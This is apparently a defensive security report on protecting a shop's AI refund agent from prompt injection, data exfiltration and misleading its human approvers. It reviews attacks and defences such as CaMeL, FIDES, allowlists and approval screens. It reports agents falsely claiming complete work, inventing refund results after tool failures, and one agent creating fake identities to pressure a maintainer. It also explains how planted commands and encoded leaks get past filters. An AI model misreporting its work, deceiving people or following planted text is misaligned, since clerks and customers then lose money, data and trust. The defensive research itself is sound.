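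For refunds, the shop can write better rules by hand. Refunds should go only to the card that paid for the order and should never total more than the customer paid. Under these rules, a stranger gains nothing from sending 200 planted commands in one morning, and a dishonest customer can recover only money they already spent at the shop. A vandal who knew other people's order numbers could still trigger refunds to honest customers, so the daily cap remains useful.

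Payments in general have no such natural recipient, and rules for them are cruder. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gateway that allowed payments only to known payees. No attack succeeded in its 20 test cases, but the two models had already resisted the attack without the gateway. The rule also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, which cut the share of harmless tasks completed from 100% to 80%. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns a written policy into rules. It reports that the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo's banking tasks fell from 46.5% to zero by the benchmark's count, although some injected payments still went through to payees that the rules already allowed.

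Rules also fail if the agent has another way to reach the payment system. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) allows only a single trusted program outside the agent to carry out actions. Each approval covers one exact request, so if anything changes the recipient afterwards, the program refuses to act.

### What separation and rules cost in tests

In CaMeL's published results with GPT-4o, no attacks on AgentDojo succeeded, but the agent completed only 53.6% of harmless tasks. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) quote these figures in *Indirect Prompt Injections* because they could not fully reproduce them. In their own runs, undefended GPT-4o completed 83.0% of harmless tasks. Shi and colleagues report that agents remained about as useful with Progent.

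Ma and colleagues retested both systems on three of AgentDojo's four settings. Each cell below shows the share of harmless tasks completed, then the share of attacks that succeeded when the attacker adapted to the defence.

| Model | No defence | CaMeL | Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% / 52.4% | 26.3% / 0.0% | 63.2% / 7.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% / 8.7% | 52.6% / 1.8% | 73.7% / 1.5% |
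| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% / 34.7% | 28.1% / 0.3% | 57.9% / 3.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5% / 16.5% | 38.6% / 0.5% | 78.9% / 4.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% / 1.8% | 40.4% / 0.5% | 63.2% / 0.5% |

CaMeL was very secure on every model but reduced usefulness by 25 to 51 percentage points. Progent reduced it by 4 to 11 points and let a few more attacks through. On Claude Haiku 4.5, which already resisted most attacks, CaMeL reduced usefulness by 30 points while removing about one successful attack in a hundred.

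CaMeL's performance loss comes partly from its privileged model having to write code to handle data, such as an order record, before seeing an example. An ordinary agent can look at the record and adapt. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore added a full description of each tool's output. Stronger models also plan better. On AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for teams of agents, CaMeL lowered scores by an average of 21.6 points across five models, but by 13.4 for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. The loss may keep shrinking as models improve, although five models are too few to establish a trend.

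The results are much worse on open-ended tasks, which are closest to the shop's work. According to Sequeira and Iqbal, the AgentDyn paper reports that CaMeL completed none of the benchmark's tasks. In Ma and colleagues' test on the same benchmark, Progent cut GPT-4o-mini's completion rate from 46.7% to 6.7%, and more than a tenth of attacks still succeeded. With a third system, ROPE, 43.3% of tasks were completed and 2.9% of attacks succeeded. ROPE checks whether each sensitive argument can be traced back to the user, and does not fix the plan in advance. Several of the researchers who ran this comparison also built ROPE, so the result needs an independent test.

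Bhagwatkar and colleagues question whether such elaborate designs are justified. Their defence simply uses a second model to delete suspicious instructions from each tool output. With GPT-4o, no AgentDojo attack succeeded and the agent completed 74.1% of harmless tasks, compared with 53.6% for CaMeL. But the researchers criticise the benchmark's attacks as weak. When Ma and colleagues adapted their attacks to DataFilter, a similar tool, the attack success rate on GPT-4o-mini rose from 12.6% to 33.4%, while CaMeL still blocked every attack on that model. CaMeL's extra protection therefore matters mainly to organisations that expect persistent attackers.

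### Text that outlives the task

In threat I2, text from a web page outlasts the task because the agent saved it in its notes. When the agent opens the notes a week later, they don't show who wrote the text, so it looks like the agent's own work. Ye and colleagues found that planted text succeeds far more often when it imitates a trusted source, which suggests that looking like the agent's own work makes the saved text more likely to succeed. A filter that scans web pages could have caught the text only when the agent read the page.

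Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated the same failure between agents. They used CaMeL to protect three agents: one that read a database, one that sent messages and one that coordinated the other two. A user asked them to send a colleague a Slack message summarising job applicants. The database contained a planted command to email the data to an outside address as well. The database agent and the coordinator treated the command as data. But the coordinator pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which took the whole request as an instruction from its user and sent the email. An agent that reads its own old notes faces much the same risk as the messaging agent.

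One remedy is to give each agent separate inputs for trusted instructions and data, and to keep the data's tags attached when it moves between agents. In a benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and 0% with the two inputs.

A provenance label does the same job for notes. Each note would carry the address of the page it came from, the date and the task. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* that such labels must persist across sessions. The shop's code could then refuse any refund whose amount or recipient came from a labelled note. The label must also survive rewording, since an agent usually summarises a page instead of copying it. CaMeL passes tags on to every value it derives from the original. Sequeira and Iqbal's system asks the agent to report the source of each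 tool-call argument. This is easier to add to an existing agent, but they do not fully trust the reports because a planted command might influence them.

Labels work less well against a false statement that changes the agent's reasoning. A note that reads "this courier's customers get their money back before any investigation" contains no amount or recipient, so a person would have to notice that it is wrong. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists memory isolation and freshness checks among the defences for stored text. For the shop, isolation could mean that refund tasks never open notes from web research, and a freshness check could delete every note after a month. A clerk could also review new notes before the agent reuses them. Couriers rarely change their claims procedures, so the clerk might need to review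 only a few notes a day, which is far less work than approving refunds.

### Persuasion without an instruction

In threat I3, a story about a ruined birthday and a crying child wins the customer a refund that the policy rules out.

Qu and colleagues call the missing protection judgement integrity. Let *q* be the user's request, *d* the text that the agent must read, and *J*(*q*, *d*) its decision. Let *δ* be an addition to the text that would not change the answer of somebody who reasoned correctly. Judgement integrity then requires, for every such addition, that

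*J*(*q*, *d* ⊕ *δ*) = *J*(*q*, *d*)

where ⊕ means adding *δ* to the text. If the kettle arrived 60 days ago and the policy allows 30, the decision should be "no" with or without the crying child.

According to one assessment, CaMeL fully protects a system against planted instructions and forbidden data flows, but neither CaMeL nor Progent protects the agent's judgement. Both control which tools the agent calls and with what arguments, so they would allow an over-generous refund if the call is permitted and its arguments are correct. An instruction detector would find no instructions in the customer's account of events, and deleting that account would remove the evidence the agent needs.

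Separating the plan from the data can even turn I1 into I3. The shop's short program needs a branch that pays refunds. A planted command can't add a new action to the program, but it can make the quarantined model answer "refund request", which sends the program down that branch. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this branch steering and describes it as a critical vulnerability that remains after the plan is safe. The more kinds of email a plan must handle, the more branches it needs. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, in runs without policy checks, the task "read a file and follow its instructions precisely" led the privileged model to write a loop with a branch for every tool. The file's contents could then determine which action ran, and two attacks succeeded.

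The definition's weakness is that someone has to decide which additions are irrelevant, which Qu and colleagues partly acknowledge when they answer the charge that it is vague. If the shop's policy lets staff make exceptions for hardship, the crying child is evidence, and an agent that ignored it would be wrong. The shop needs to decide what counts as a reason before it can say that the agent was manipulated. It can then measure the problem by giving the agent fifty old complaints twice, once as written and once with a sad story added, and counting how many decisions change.

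### When the agent must read the text to decide

The shop can't keep a complaint away from the model that assesses it, but it can limit what the model decides. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), which Willison quotes with approval, recommends constraining agents so that they can't solve arbitrary tasks. In the shop, a model without tools could read the complaint and fill in a form with the order number, the item, one fault from a short list, and whether the customer attached a photo. Ordinary code would then apply the returns policy to the form. The form has no field for the ruined birthday, so that detail can't directly affect the result. It could still nudge the model towards ticking "arrived broken" when the customer's account is ambiguous. Complaints that don't fit the form would have to go to a clerk.

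A form doesn't stop a customer who dropped the kettle from claiming that it arrived cracked. But the shop can check the claim against records the customer didn't write, such as the courier's delivery date and the customer's earlier refunds. A third claim for a cracked kettle in one year deserves a closer look.

If the shop wants its agent to be generous, it can set limits in code. For example, it could let the agent grant up to €20 beyond what the policy allows, with a limit of €300 a day across all customers. A moving story could still get a customer €20, but a hundred such stories in one day would cost the shop only €300.

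## How does private data leave an agent, and what stops it?

Private data can leave the agent by at least six routes, most of which look like ordinary work. This differs from the shop's money, which can leave only through the refund tool, where code can track the total refunded and block further refunds at a cap.

| Route | How the data gets out | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Email | The agent writes private details into a message | The recipient, and the company that runs the mail service |
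| Fetched web address | The agent puts data into the address it requests | The site's owner |
| Loaded image | The agent's answer includes a picture, and the clerk's browser requests it from an address with data in it | Whoever hosts the picture |
| Shared document | The agent fills in a page that outsiders can open | Everyone with access to the page |
| Misdirected reply | The agent picks the wrong record or the wrong recipient | Usually another customer |
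| Logs | The shop's software stores the records that the agent read | Anyone who can open the logs, including an outside company that stores them |

The image route is easy to overlook because it involves no tool call. The browser makes the request when the clerk opens the answer. The agent has no tool for shared documents yet, but it would need one if a courier wanted claims entered in a shared spreadsheet.

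In the register, D1 and D2 are thefts that begin with a planted command. D3 is an accident in which the agent replies with the wrong record or to the wrong person, so a filter that looks for planted commands won't catch it. Qu and colleagues point out that private data can cross a boundary even when every tool call matches what the user wanted. In one of their examples, an agent loads passwords while debugging a program, and they end up in an outgoing email.

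Some leaks fall between the two, because an outsider asks for the data without planting any command. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with access to a man's diagnosis, which his ex-wife wanted. The agent's instructions told it to get the man's consent whenever somebody requested information. But when the ex-wife invited it to contribute to a shared page, the agent treated this as teamwork instead of a request and never asked him. Three attacks of this general kind extracted 43.8% to 75.6% of the protected items, compared with 1.9% to 3.0% for older attacks, which the instructions were designed to resist.

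### Why checking the final answer is not enough

A filter that looks for personal data in the agent's final answer may run too late, because a tool call can already have sent the data out. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They gave an agent a made-up secret and asked it to summarise web pages that contained a planted command to send the secret to an outside server. The agent's software automatically fetched each page along with its title and description, which people rarely read. The researchers varied the command's position, how the agent reached the page, and whether the command told the agent to send the secret whole or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times.

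The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of the 480 runs, or 88%, and in none of the 120 runs with harmless pages. In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's final answer showed no sign of the leak. Splitting the secret across requests lowered the share of runs that reached the server from 99% to 77%, but a filter that checks one request at a time would then have only a few characters to examine, and these can look like routine technical data.

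The 88% figure does not estimate the shop's risk, because it comes from a small 2024 model with minimal instructions and a secret in plain view. The finding about the final answer applies more widely, because any agent sends the request before it writes the answer.

Moving the filter to the tool call solves the timing problem, but a filter that receives only the text still lacks the information to judge whether a disclosure is appropriate. Suppose the agent emails somebody the words "14 Mill Lane". The same email is routine if the recipient lives there and dangerous if the recipient is a violent former partner of the person who does. Shim and colleagues argue that whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on who is asking, why, and how they are related to the data's owner. *APPA* (2026), a paper on controlling data flows in agents, concludes that content filters cannot replace rules about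 sources and recipients when an agent makes an honest mistake.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot searches a company's emails, files and chats to answer employees' questions. In January 2025, the security research team Aim Labs reported a flaw in Copilot that they called EchoLeak, which the team describes in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025). An outsider only had to email an employee. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering a question, private data could go to the outsider's server without the employee clicking on anything. The data at risk included the chat history and any company documents that Copilot had retrieved for the conversation.

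Four protections failed. Microsoft's injection classifier passed the email, which read like ordinary instructions to a colleague. The software that removes outside links missed some. The browser could load images only from approved addresses, but one approved Microsoft service would forward requests elsewhere. Copilot normally lists the sources it has used, but the attacker could keep the email off that list.

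According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Microsoft finished fixing the flaw in May 2025 and said it had affected no customers. Ravia believes no customer setting could have prevented the attack. Aim Labs' recommendation of its own guardrail is a sales pitch, but Microsoft's repair confirms that the flaw was real.

That repair did not end such leaks. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a different chain of flaws in the same product, which could expose emails, meeting details and files after one click. The Next Web reported that the link was on a genuine Microsoft address and that Microsoft rated the flaw critical. Microsoft's listed defences include blocking "known data exfiltration methods", but each of these chains included a method that was new when researchers found it.

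### Giving the agent only the record it needs

Data that the agent never receives cannot leave by any of the six routes, so data minimisation is the only one of the four controls in this section that works without anyone having to predict the route. Microsoft's rule of thumb for designers is that whatever an agent can do at a user's request can also happen through the model's mistake or an attacker's injection. Microsoft's guidance on prompt injection therefore recommends giving agents minimal privileges and revoking those privileges after each use.

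The order lookup is the tool to change in the shop. If the agent can search by surname, one search might put 40 customers' addresses into the model's input, and one planted command could leak them all. The shop's code could instead identify the customer from the email's verified sender and return only that customer's orders. A thief who wanted 1,000 customers' addresses would then need 1,000 successful attacks.

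The tool can also return fewer details. To answer a question about a late parcel, the agent needs a tracking number and a delivery date, but no street address. It doesn't need the customer's email address either, because the mail tool can accept a case number and ordinary code can fill in the recipient. This removes much of D3, since the model no longer chooses whom to write to.

Each task should start with an empty model input, and the agent's notes should contain no customer details. Qu and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads a private budget in one session, keeps it in memory, and reveals it to a different user in the next. The logs can store an order's number instead of its contents, and the shop can still work out later what the agent read.

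Minimisation can't protect the data that a task needs. It also creates work for the clerk, because a customer who writes from a new email account won't match any record.

### Limiting where data can go

An allowlist is a list of permitted destinations, and code blocks requests to any other. Lan and colleagues compared one with defences that rely on the model, in 30 runs each. Without any defence, every attack succeeded. A stern instruction to ignore commands in web content reduced the success rate to 67%, and labelling the content as untrusted made no difference on its own. Using both reduced the rate to 57%, while the allowlist blocked every attempt.

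The test was easy because the researchers had chosen an attacker's address that was obviously not on the list. Real attackers can use a hijacked page on a permitted site, or a permitted service that forwards requests, as in EchoLeak. Even careful designs can have such gaps. Willison had been impressed by the protections against data theft in Claude's tool for fetching web pages, but in 2026 he reported that Ayush Paul had found a flaw in them.

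The shop can keep its lists very short, letting the agent fetch only the couriers' tracking pages and write only to the customer whose case it is handling. But even a short list doesn't control what the agent sends to the destinations on it.

### Approving a destination does not approve the contents

Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, tested this problem in November. Their coding agent did small jobs, such as uploading a status report to an approved service. In the attack tasks, text planted in the project's files told it to do something harmful, such as adding a secret to the upload. They combined four controls:

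- A *guard* checked each proposed tool call, including its destination, but not the contents of a message.
- A *sandbox*, a closed environment for running the agent's tools, had no network connection and prevented changes to protected files.
- A *mediator* outside the sandbox sent the requests that the guard had approved.
- A *line check* made the mediator refuse any message that contained a complete line from a file of secrets.

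The first series had seven attack tasks and four harmless ones, and the second had 18 and 12. Singh and Srinivasa ran every task twice in each of five configurations, for a total of 110 runs in the first series and 300 in the second. They counted a run as harmful if the secret reached either of two test servers, if the agent contacted the unapproved server, or if a protected file changed. They checked this using saved files and the servers' own records, because a control's log may show a block even when the data got through by another path.

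| Configuration | Harmful attack runs, first series | Harmless tasks completed, first series | Harmful attack runs, second series | Harmless tasks completed, second series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 7 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Guard | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox | 0 of 14 | 6 of 8 | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| Guard, sandbox and mediator | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
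| The same with the line check | 0 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

The sandbox prevented all the measured harm, but every harmless task that needed the network failed. The mediator allowed all of those uploads again, but it also delivered secrets, because the guard had approved the service's address and no control had checked the message.

The line check stopped the leaks in the first series without blocking any harmless task. In the second series it missed one attack both times, when the agent sent the secret value without the name that came before it in the file. In a separate series of 72 runs, it also missed both attacks that sent the secret in encoded form. The researchers' harm detector missed three encoded leaks in that series, which they found only by decoding the messages separately. A similar search of the two main series found no more leaks.

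Singh and Srinivasa repeated the experiment with existing software, using SafeAgents as the guard and OpenShell as the sandbox. OpenShell alone allowed no harm in 12 attack runs but completed only two of four harmless runs. With SafeAgents and a mediator added, all four harmless runs succeeded, but encoded secrets got out in both runs of one attack. Twelve of the 80 runs in this series have no result because SafeAgents' judge model returned no readable verdict. When Singh and Srinivasa replayed those cases, the judge reached its output limit each time, and raising the limit fixed the problem.

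The results show that such a leak can happen, but they give little evidence of how often it would. The researchers used one locally run model, wrote the tasks themselves and did not adapt the attacks to the defences. They work for a company, Suprep AI Labs, and built the main guard and the mediator they tested. They calculate that zero harmful runs out of 14 is compatible with a true rate of up to 19% on such tasks, and zero out of 36 with up to 8%.

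### Checking what is sent

A content check can search for forbidden text or permit only known text. The line check searches for forbidden text, as do two filters that Lan and colleagues tested, one for telltale words and one for random-looking strings. Both filters appear to have stopped every leak, but the share of runs in which the agent tried to send the secret also fell, from 100% to 23% with one filter and to zero with the other. A filter that acts only after the agent proposes a request can't explain that drop.

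For the second kind, Singh and Srinivasa allowed only one public message, in four exact forms. This rule blocked both attacks but also both harmless uploads, because the agent had written a line break in a different notation. After each of the four refusals, the agent reported that it had published the message. The researchers then changed the rule to accept other notations for the same message. In four new runs, both harmless uploads went through and both attacks failed, so the strict formatting, rather than the check on contents, had blocked the harmless uploads.

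The shop could apply this idea to routine replies. The agent would choose a template such as "Your parcel is due on…", and ordinary code would fill in the date from the customer's order. Code could also build the courier's tracking link from the tracking number, so the agent could not add anything to it. Unusual complaints need free-text replies, and for those the shop would need a clerk or another kind of check.

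An agent that can only choose from a fixed list can still reveal a little to someone who can observe its choices. A choice among 1,000 permitted pages conveys up to log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. A 16-digit card number contains about 53 bits, so six page requests could in principle reveal it. Limiting the agent to two requests per task would prevent it from revealing the full number in one task.

### Labels that follow the data

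In their 72-run series, Singh and Srinivasa also tried a blunter rule, which blocked all web requests and shell commands once the agent had opened a file of secrets. This stopped the encoded leaks but also blocked every harmless upload the agent attempted afterwards. Information-flow control applies the same idea more precisely. It records who may read each piece of data and compares that with who is about to receive it.

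Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a system from Microsoft that gives all data two labels. One says whether the data is trusted. The other can list its permitted readers, which works as follows:

1. When a tool returns data, it attaches a label. Anna's order record has the readers {Anna, staff}.
2. Text that draws on several sources gets only the readers they have in common. If *S*(*x*) and *S*(*y*) are the readers of two sources, the readers of the combined text *z* are *S*(*z*) = *S*(*x*) ∩ *S*(*y*).
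3. Before a message leaves, code checks that all its recipients *R* are permitted readers, or *R* ⊆ *S*(*z*).

If the agent is answering Anna and looks up Ben's order by mistake as well as hers, the combined label is {Anna, staff} ∩ {Ben, staff} = {staff}, so the code blocks the reply to Anna. It would also block the agent from putting the data into a stranger's web address. The check doesn't have to recognise an address or detect an attack, and encoding the data doesn't remove its label. It therefore covers D1, D2 and most of D3.

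A model may draw on anything in its input, so once it reads one restricted record, everything the agent writes afterwards is restricted too. FIDES, like CaMeL, can hide such data from the main model in variables, but it also lets the main model open a variable when necessary, after which the stricter label applies. The main model can also ask a quarantined model a yes-or-no question about the hidden text. The shop might allow the agent to act on the answer because it reveals only one bit of information.

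With GPT-4o on the AgentDojo benchmark, 152 attacks succeeded against an undefended agent and 21 against FIDES with its policy checks off. With the checks on, none succeeded. The benchmark counted three successes, but the researchers inspected these and found no breach of the policy. The table shows the share of harmless tasks completed.

| Setting | No defence | Labels and checks only | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
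| Office workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Part of the loss occurs because the model handles variables poorly. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that the comparison with an undefended agent may also be unfair, because many companies would make such an agent ask a person before every consequential action. Prudentia, their successor to FIDES, shows the model the labels and rules so that it can take them into account when planning. With the model o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of AgentDojo's tasks without any human approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an agent that had to ask before every consequential action.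 Labels could therefore save the shop's clerk some time.

Copying Microsoft's policy unchanged would leave D3 partly open. In Kolluri and colleagues' tests, the policy allowed a message if its recipients were permitted to read the data in it or if no untrusted text had influenced the decision to send it. An agent that confuses two customers while working only from trusted text meets the second condition, so it could send one customer's data to the other. The shop should therefore require every message to meet the first condition.

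Labels also have to be present and correct. Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework in May as an experimental feature. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) warns that the software treats data from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. If the shop's developers forgot to label the order database, the system would let the agent send customers' addresses anywhere.

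Labels also become useless if every piece of data ends up with every label, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls "label explosion". *Sightline* (2026) presents a method for estimating which inputs influenced a tool call, so that the system can drop the labels from the others. The method removed more surplus labels than any of seven earlier methods, but its lead over the best of them, which removed 38.3%, could be due to chance. It also dropped a few labels that mattered, though no attack got through as a result.

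Shim and colleagues built FlowSeal to stop leaks that involve no planted command. It labels each record with its owner and checks every attempt to write or share, regardless of the agent's reasoning. Against the shared-page attack, it cut leaks from 52.2% to 0.5%. The agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks with FlowSeal, close to the 75.9% it completed with the best rival defence. FlowSeal still uses a language model to judge whether a message reveals a protected record, although that model is not shown the conversation with the attacker. Shim and colleagues did not test FlowSeal against prompt injection.

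Labels have two further gaps. FIDES tracks data that the agent copies or summarises, but not what an observer could infer from the order of the agent's actions. A label can name Anna as a permitted reader, but it can't verify who is using her email account. If a thief has taken over the account, the shop's code will treat the thief as Anna and send them her order history on request.

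## How can an agent mislead the people who approve its actions or rely on it?

Rules and labels can control where the agent sends money and data, but not whether it tells people the truth. The shop's clerk relies partly on the agent's summaries when deciding on refunds above €200, and customers act on emails from the shop's address. The register lists three ways the agent can mislead them.

| Threat | Who is persuaded | Of what | Does it need an attacker? |
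|---|---|---|---|
| H1: false summary | The clerk | The shop owes this particular refund | No. A planted command can cause it, but so can the agent's own error |
| H2: false message | A customer or colleague | Something untrue, such as that a refund is on its way | No, for the same reason |
| H3: routine approval | The clerk | Requests are nearly always fine, so there is no need to read this one | No, though a thief benefits from it |

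H3 can happen even if every summary is accurate. After approving 200 correct requests, the clerk may stop reading them and approve one that is wrong.

### Why filters pass a false sentence

Suppose a refund fails, but the agent writes to the customer, "We have refunded €140 to your card, and it should arrive within three days." The sentence is false, but it contains no command, insult, card number or malicious link, so it matches none of the categories that a filter such as Model Armor looks for. A classifier that sees only the text can't distinguish it from the same sentence sent to the many customers whose refunds succeeded, because the difference is in the payment system's records.

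### False accounts given to the clerk

Agents often misreport their own work even when nobody is attacking them. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models long file-review jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service, and compared each final report with a record of what the agent had read. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent had not looked at every file, even though reading a single line counted as looking at a file. 80.4% of the reports on these incomplete reviews were misleading. Most of the misleading reports claimed a complete review, and the rest didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review also missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had looked at every file.

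A refund summary draws on one email and one order, so the shop's error rate may be much lower. But the same kind of error could cost the shop money, such as when the agent reports that it checked both the photo and the return but checked only the photo. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classified failures that users reported, and 10.3% of them involved an agent giving a false account of what it had done. This percentage covers only reported failures, so it doesn't measure how often the problem occurs across all tasks.

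People also rarely notice when an attacker has compromised their agent. In *Are You Sure?*, 303 people used compromised agents for jobs such as choosing a candidate or answering email. With only a notice at the start, they spotted something odd 8.6% of the time. A reminder beside each answer raised this to 20%, and an alert that interrupted their work raised it to 25%. The alert helped most where checking was easy. Detection rose from 9.8% to 50% in a web search task, but only from 9.3% to 15% in an email task. Some people who missed the attack trusted the agent more because of the warnings, which they took as a sign of a well-designed system.

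Every task contained an attack, so the study can't show how often people would have suspected an honest agent. The paper also gives conflicting sizes for the three groups, which makes the exact percentages less reliable. Still, the low rates suggest that the shop can't expect its clerk to detect a false summary just by reading it.

Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Lies-in-the-Loop” Attack Undermines AI Safety Dialogs* reports that researchers have shown approval dialogues can misrepresent the action being approved.

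### False statements to customers and colleagues

A planted command could make the agent email a customer asking them to pay a "redelivery fee" to a thief. The email would come from the shop's real address, so the usual advice to check the sender wouldn't protect the customer.

An agent can make false statements after a tool fails, even when no attacker is involved. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reports that in 10–25% of cases, depending on the prompt, agents whose tool had failed stated a value they didn't have or invented a reason for withholding one. In an example from *AgentDecept* (2026), an agent handling an Amazon return made up return identifiers and claimed success, although its tools had reported errors. A customer who received such a message might throw away the packaging or miss the deadline for a real return.

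This problem is fairly easy to reduce. In the tests of failed tools, the result depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response clearly showed the failure. Adding a sentence that named a failure state to the prompt also cut false answers to about a tenth. The shop's refund tool should therefore return "failed" or "unknown", never an empty result that the agent has to interpret.

An agent may also deceive people to finish its task. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing agents on a hacking exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* describes one agent that tried to add malicious code to a real public software project. Without being told to deceive anyone, it then created several fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off some safety filters,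 and it found unsanctioned actions in only 10 of 122 runs. The case shows that such behaviour is possible, but it is weak evidence of how likely it is in a shop.

### How far language models change people's minds

The best evidence on persuasion comes from politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about a political issue. The researchers told each model to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no such conversation.

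The average conversation moved people 9.4 points towards the model's position. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point. Models told to use facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could.

The researchers also checked 466,769 claims that the models made and rated 81% as accurate, but the more persuasive settings tended to be less accurate. When they told one version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. But false claims didn't seem to cause the extra persuasion, since telling another model to make things up produced more false claims without clearly making it more persuasive. More likely, models persuade by supplying many checkable details, and are less accurate when they supply more.

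This is a reason to be wary of a refund summary full of dates, policy clauses and descriptions of photos. It may convince the clerk even if the details are wrong, and asking the agent for a fuller justification could make that worse. But the experiment measured opinions rather than approvals. A clerk can look up whether a parcel came back, whereas a view on taxation can't be checked that way. The clerk also reads a short text instead of talking with the agent for nine minutes. In the closest comparison, a 200-word message by GPT-4.5 moved readers about 7 points, and a conversation with the same model moved people 3.6 points more.

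### When approval becomes a habit

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked users for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so these figures don't prove that users were careless. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code asked them to approve, so they can be critical when the question seems worth their attention.

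Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous permission request. It had a research company hire 1,053 testers for a coding study, without telling them what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission request contained a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, in which a classifier reviews each action in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands.

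These numbers are more relevant to the shop than the persuasion results, because the testers were approving actions. But they worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at stake, and Anthropic published the results to support making auto mode the default. A command line is also harder to read than "refund €900". The shop's clerk might do considerably better than 13.6%, but would probably also get worse as the requests piled up.

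Hospitals have faced this problem for longer. Prescribing software warns doctors when two drugs may interact, and *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research in which doctors overrode 49% to 96% of these alerts, with a median of 87%. At one hospital, staff received an average of 48 alerts per admission, and a later review found 92% of them clinically insignificant. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it to give 75% fewer alerts, which staff accepted more readily.

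An override may be the right decision, though. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* warns against equating overrides with inattention, since the alert may be a duplicate or the doctor may know of an exception. Alerts about specific risks can also have much higher acceptance rates. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, doctors accepted 63% (1,479 of 2,361) of warnings that a patient's genes affected how the body handles certain painkillers.

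The hospital evidence supports giving people fewer and more specific warnings, but it doesn't predict how often a clerk will approve a bad refund, because a doctor who ignores an alert has already made the decision, while a clerk who clicks "approve" without reading accepts the agent's decision on a case that nobody at the shop has thought about.

### Two screens for one refund

Suppose a customer claims that a €900 espresso machine arrived with a cracked water tank. The shop requires customers to send such items back before it pays. This customer hasn't, but the agent's summary says otherwise. A screen built from that summary might look like this:

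```
REFUND REQUEST: €900

The customer's espresso machine arrived with a cracked water tank. The customer has sent it back, and the claim meets our 30-day policy. I recommend a full refund.

[Approve]   [Reject]
```

The clerk has no reason to refuse. Software could build a different screen from the refund tool's actual arguments and the shop's records:

```
REFUND €900.00 to the card that paid for order 58213

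Policy      Within 30 days of delivery, after the item is back
Delivered   6 November, 18 days ago     [courier's record]
Returned    No parcel received          [warehouse scanner]
Refunds     2 in the past year, €340    [payment system]

IF YOU APPROVE: the shop pays €900 and does not have the
machine. You can cancel the payment until 18:00 today.

Agent's note (not checked): "Customer has sent it back."

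[Open customer's email]   [Approve]   [Reject]
```

The second screen gets its information about the return from the warehouse scanner rather than the order record, which the agent can alter through the refund tool. The screen also shows whether the clerk can undo the payment, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, recommends.

Showing the approver the exact arguments isn't enough. In this case, the amount, order and card are all correct, and the refund is wrong only because the machine never came back. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) studied requests of this kind in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In one of their examples, a user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file, then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and the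 tool are both allowed, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know what is in the file.

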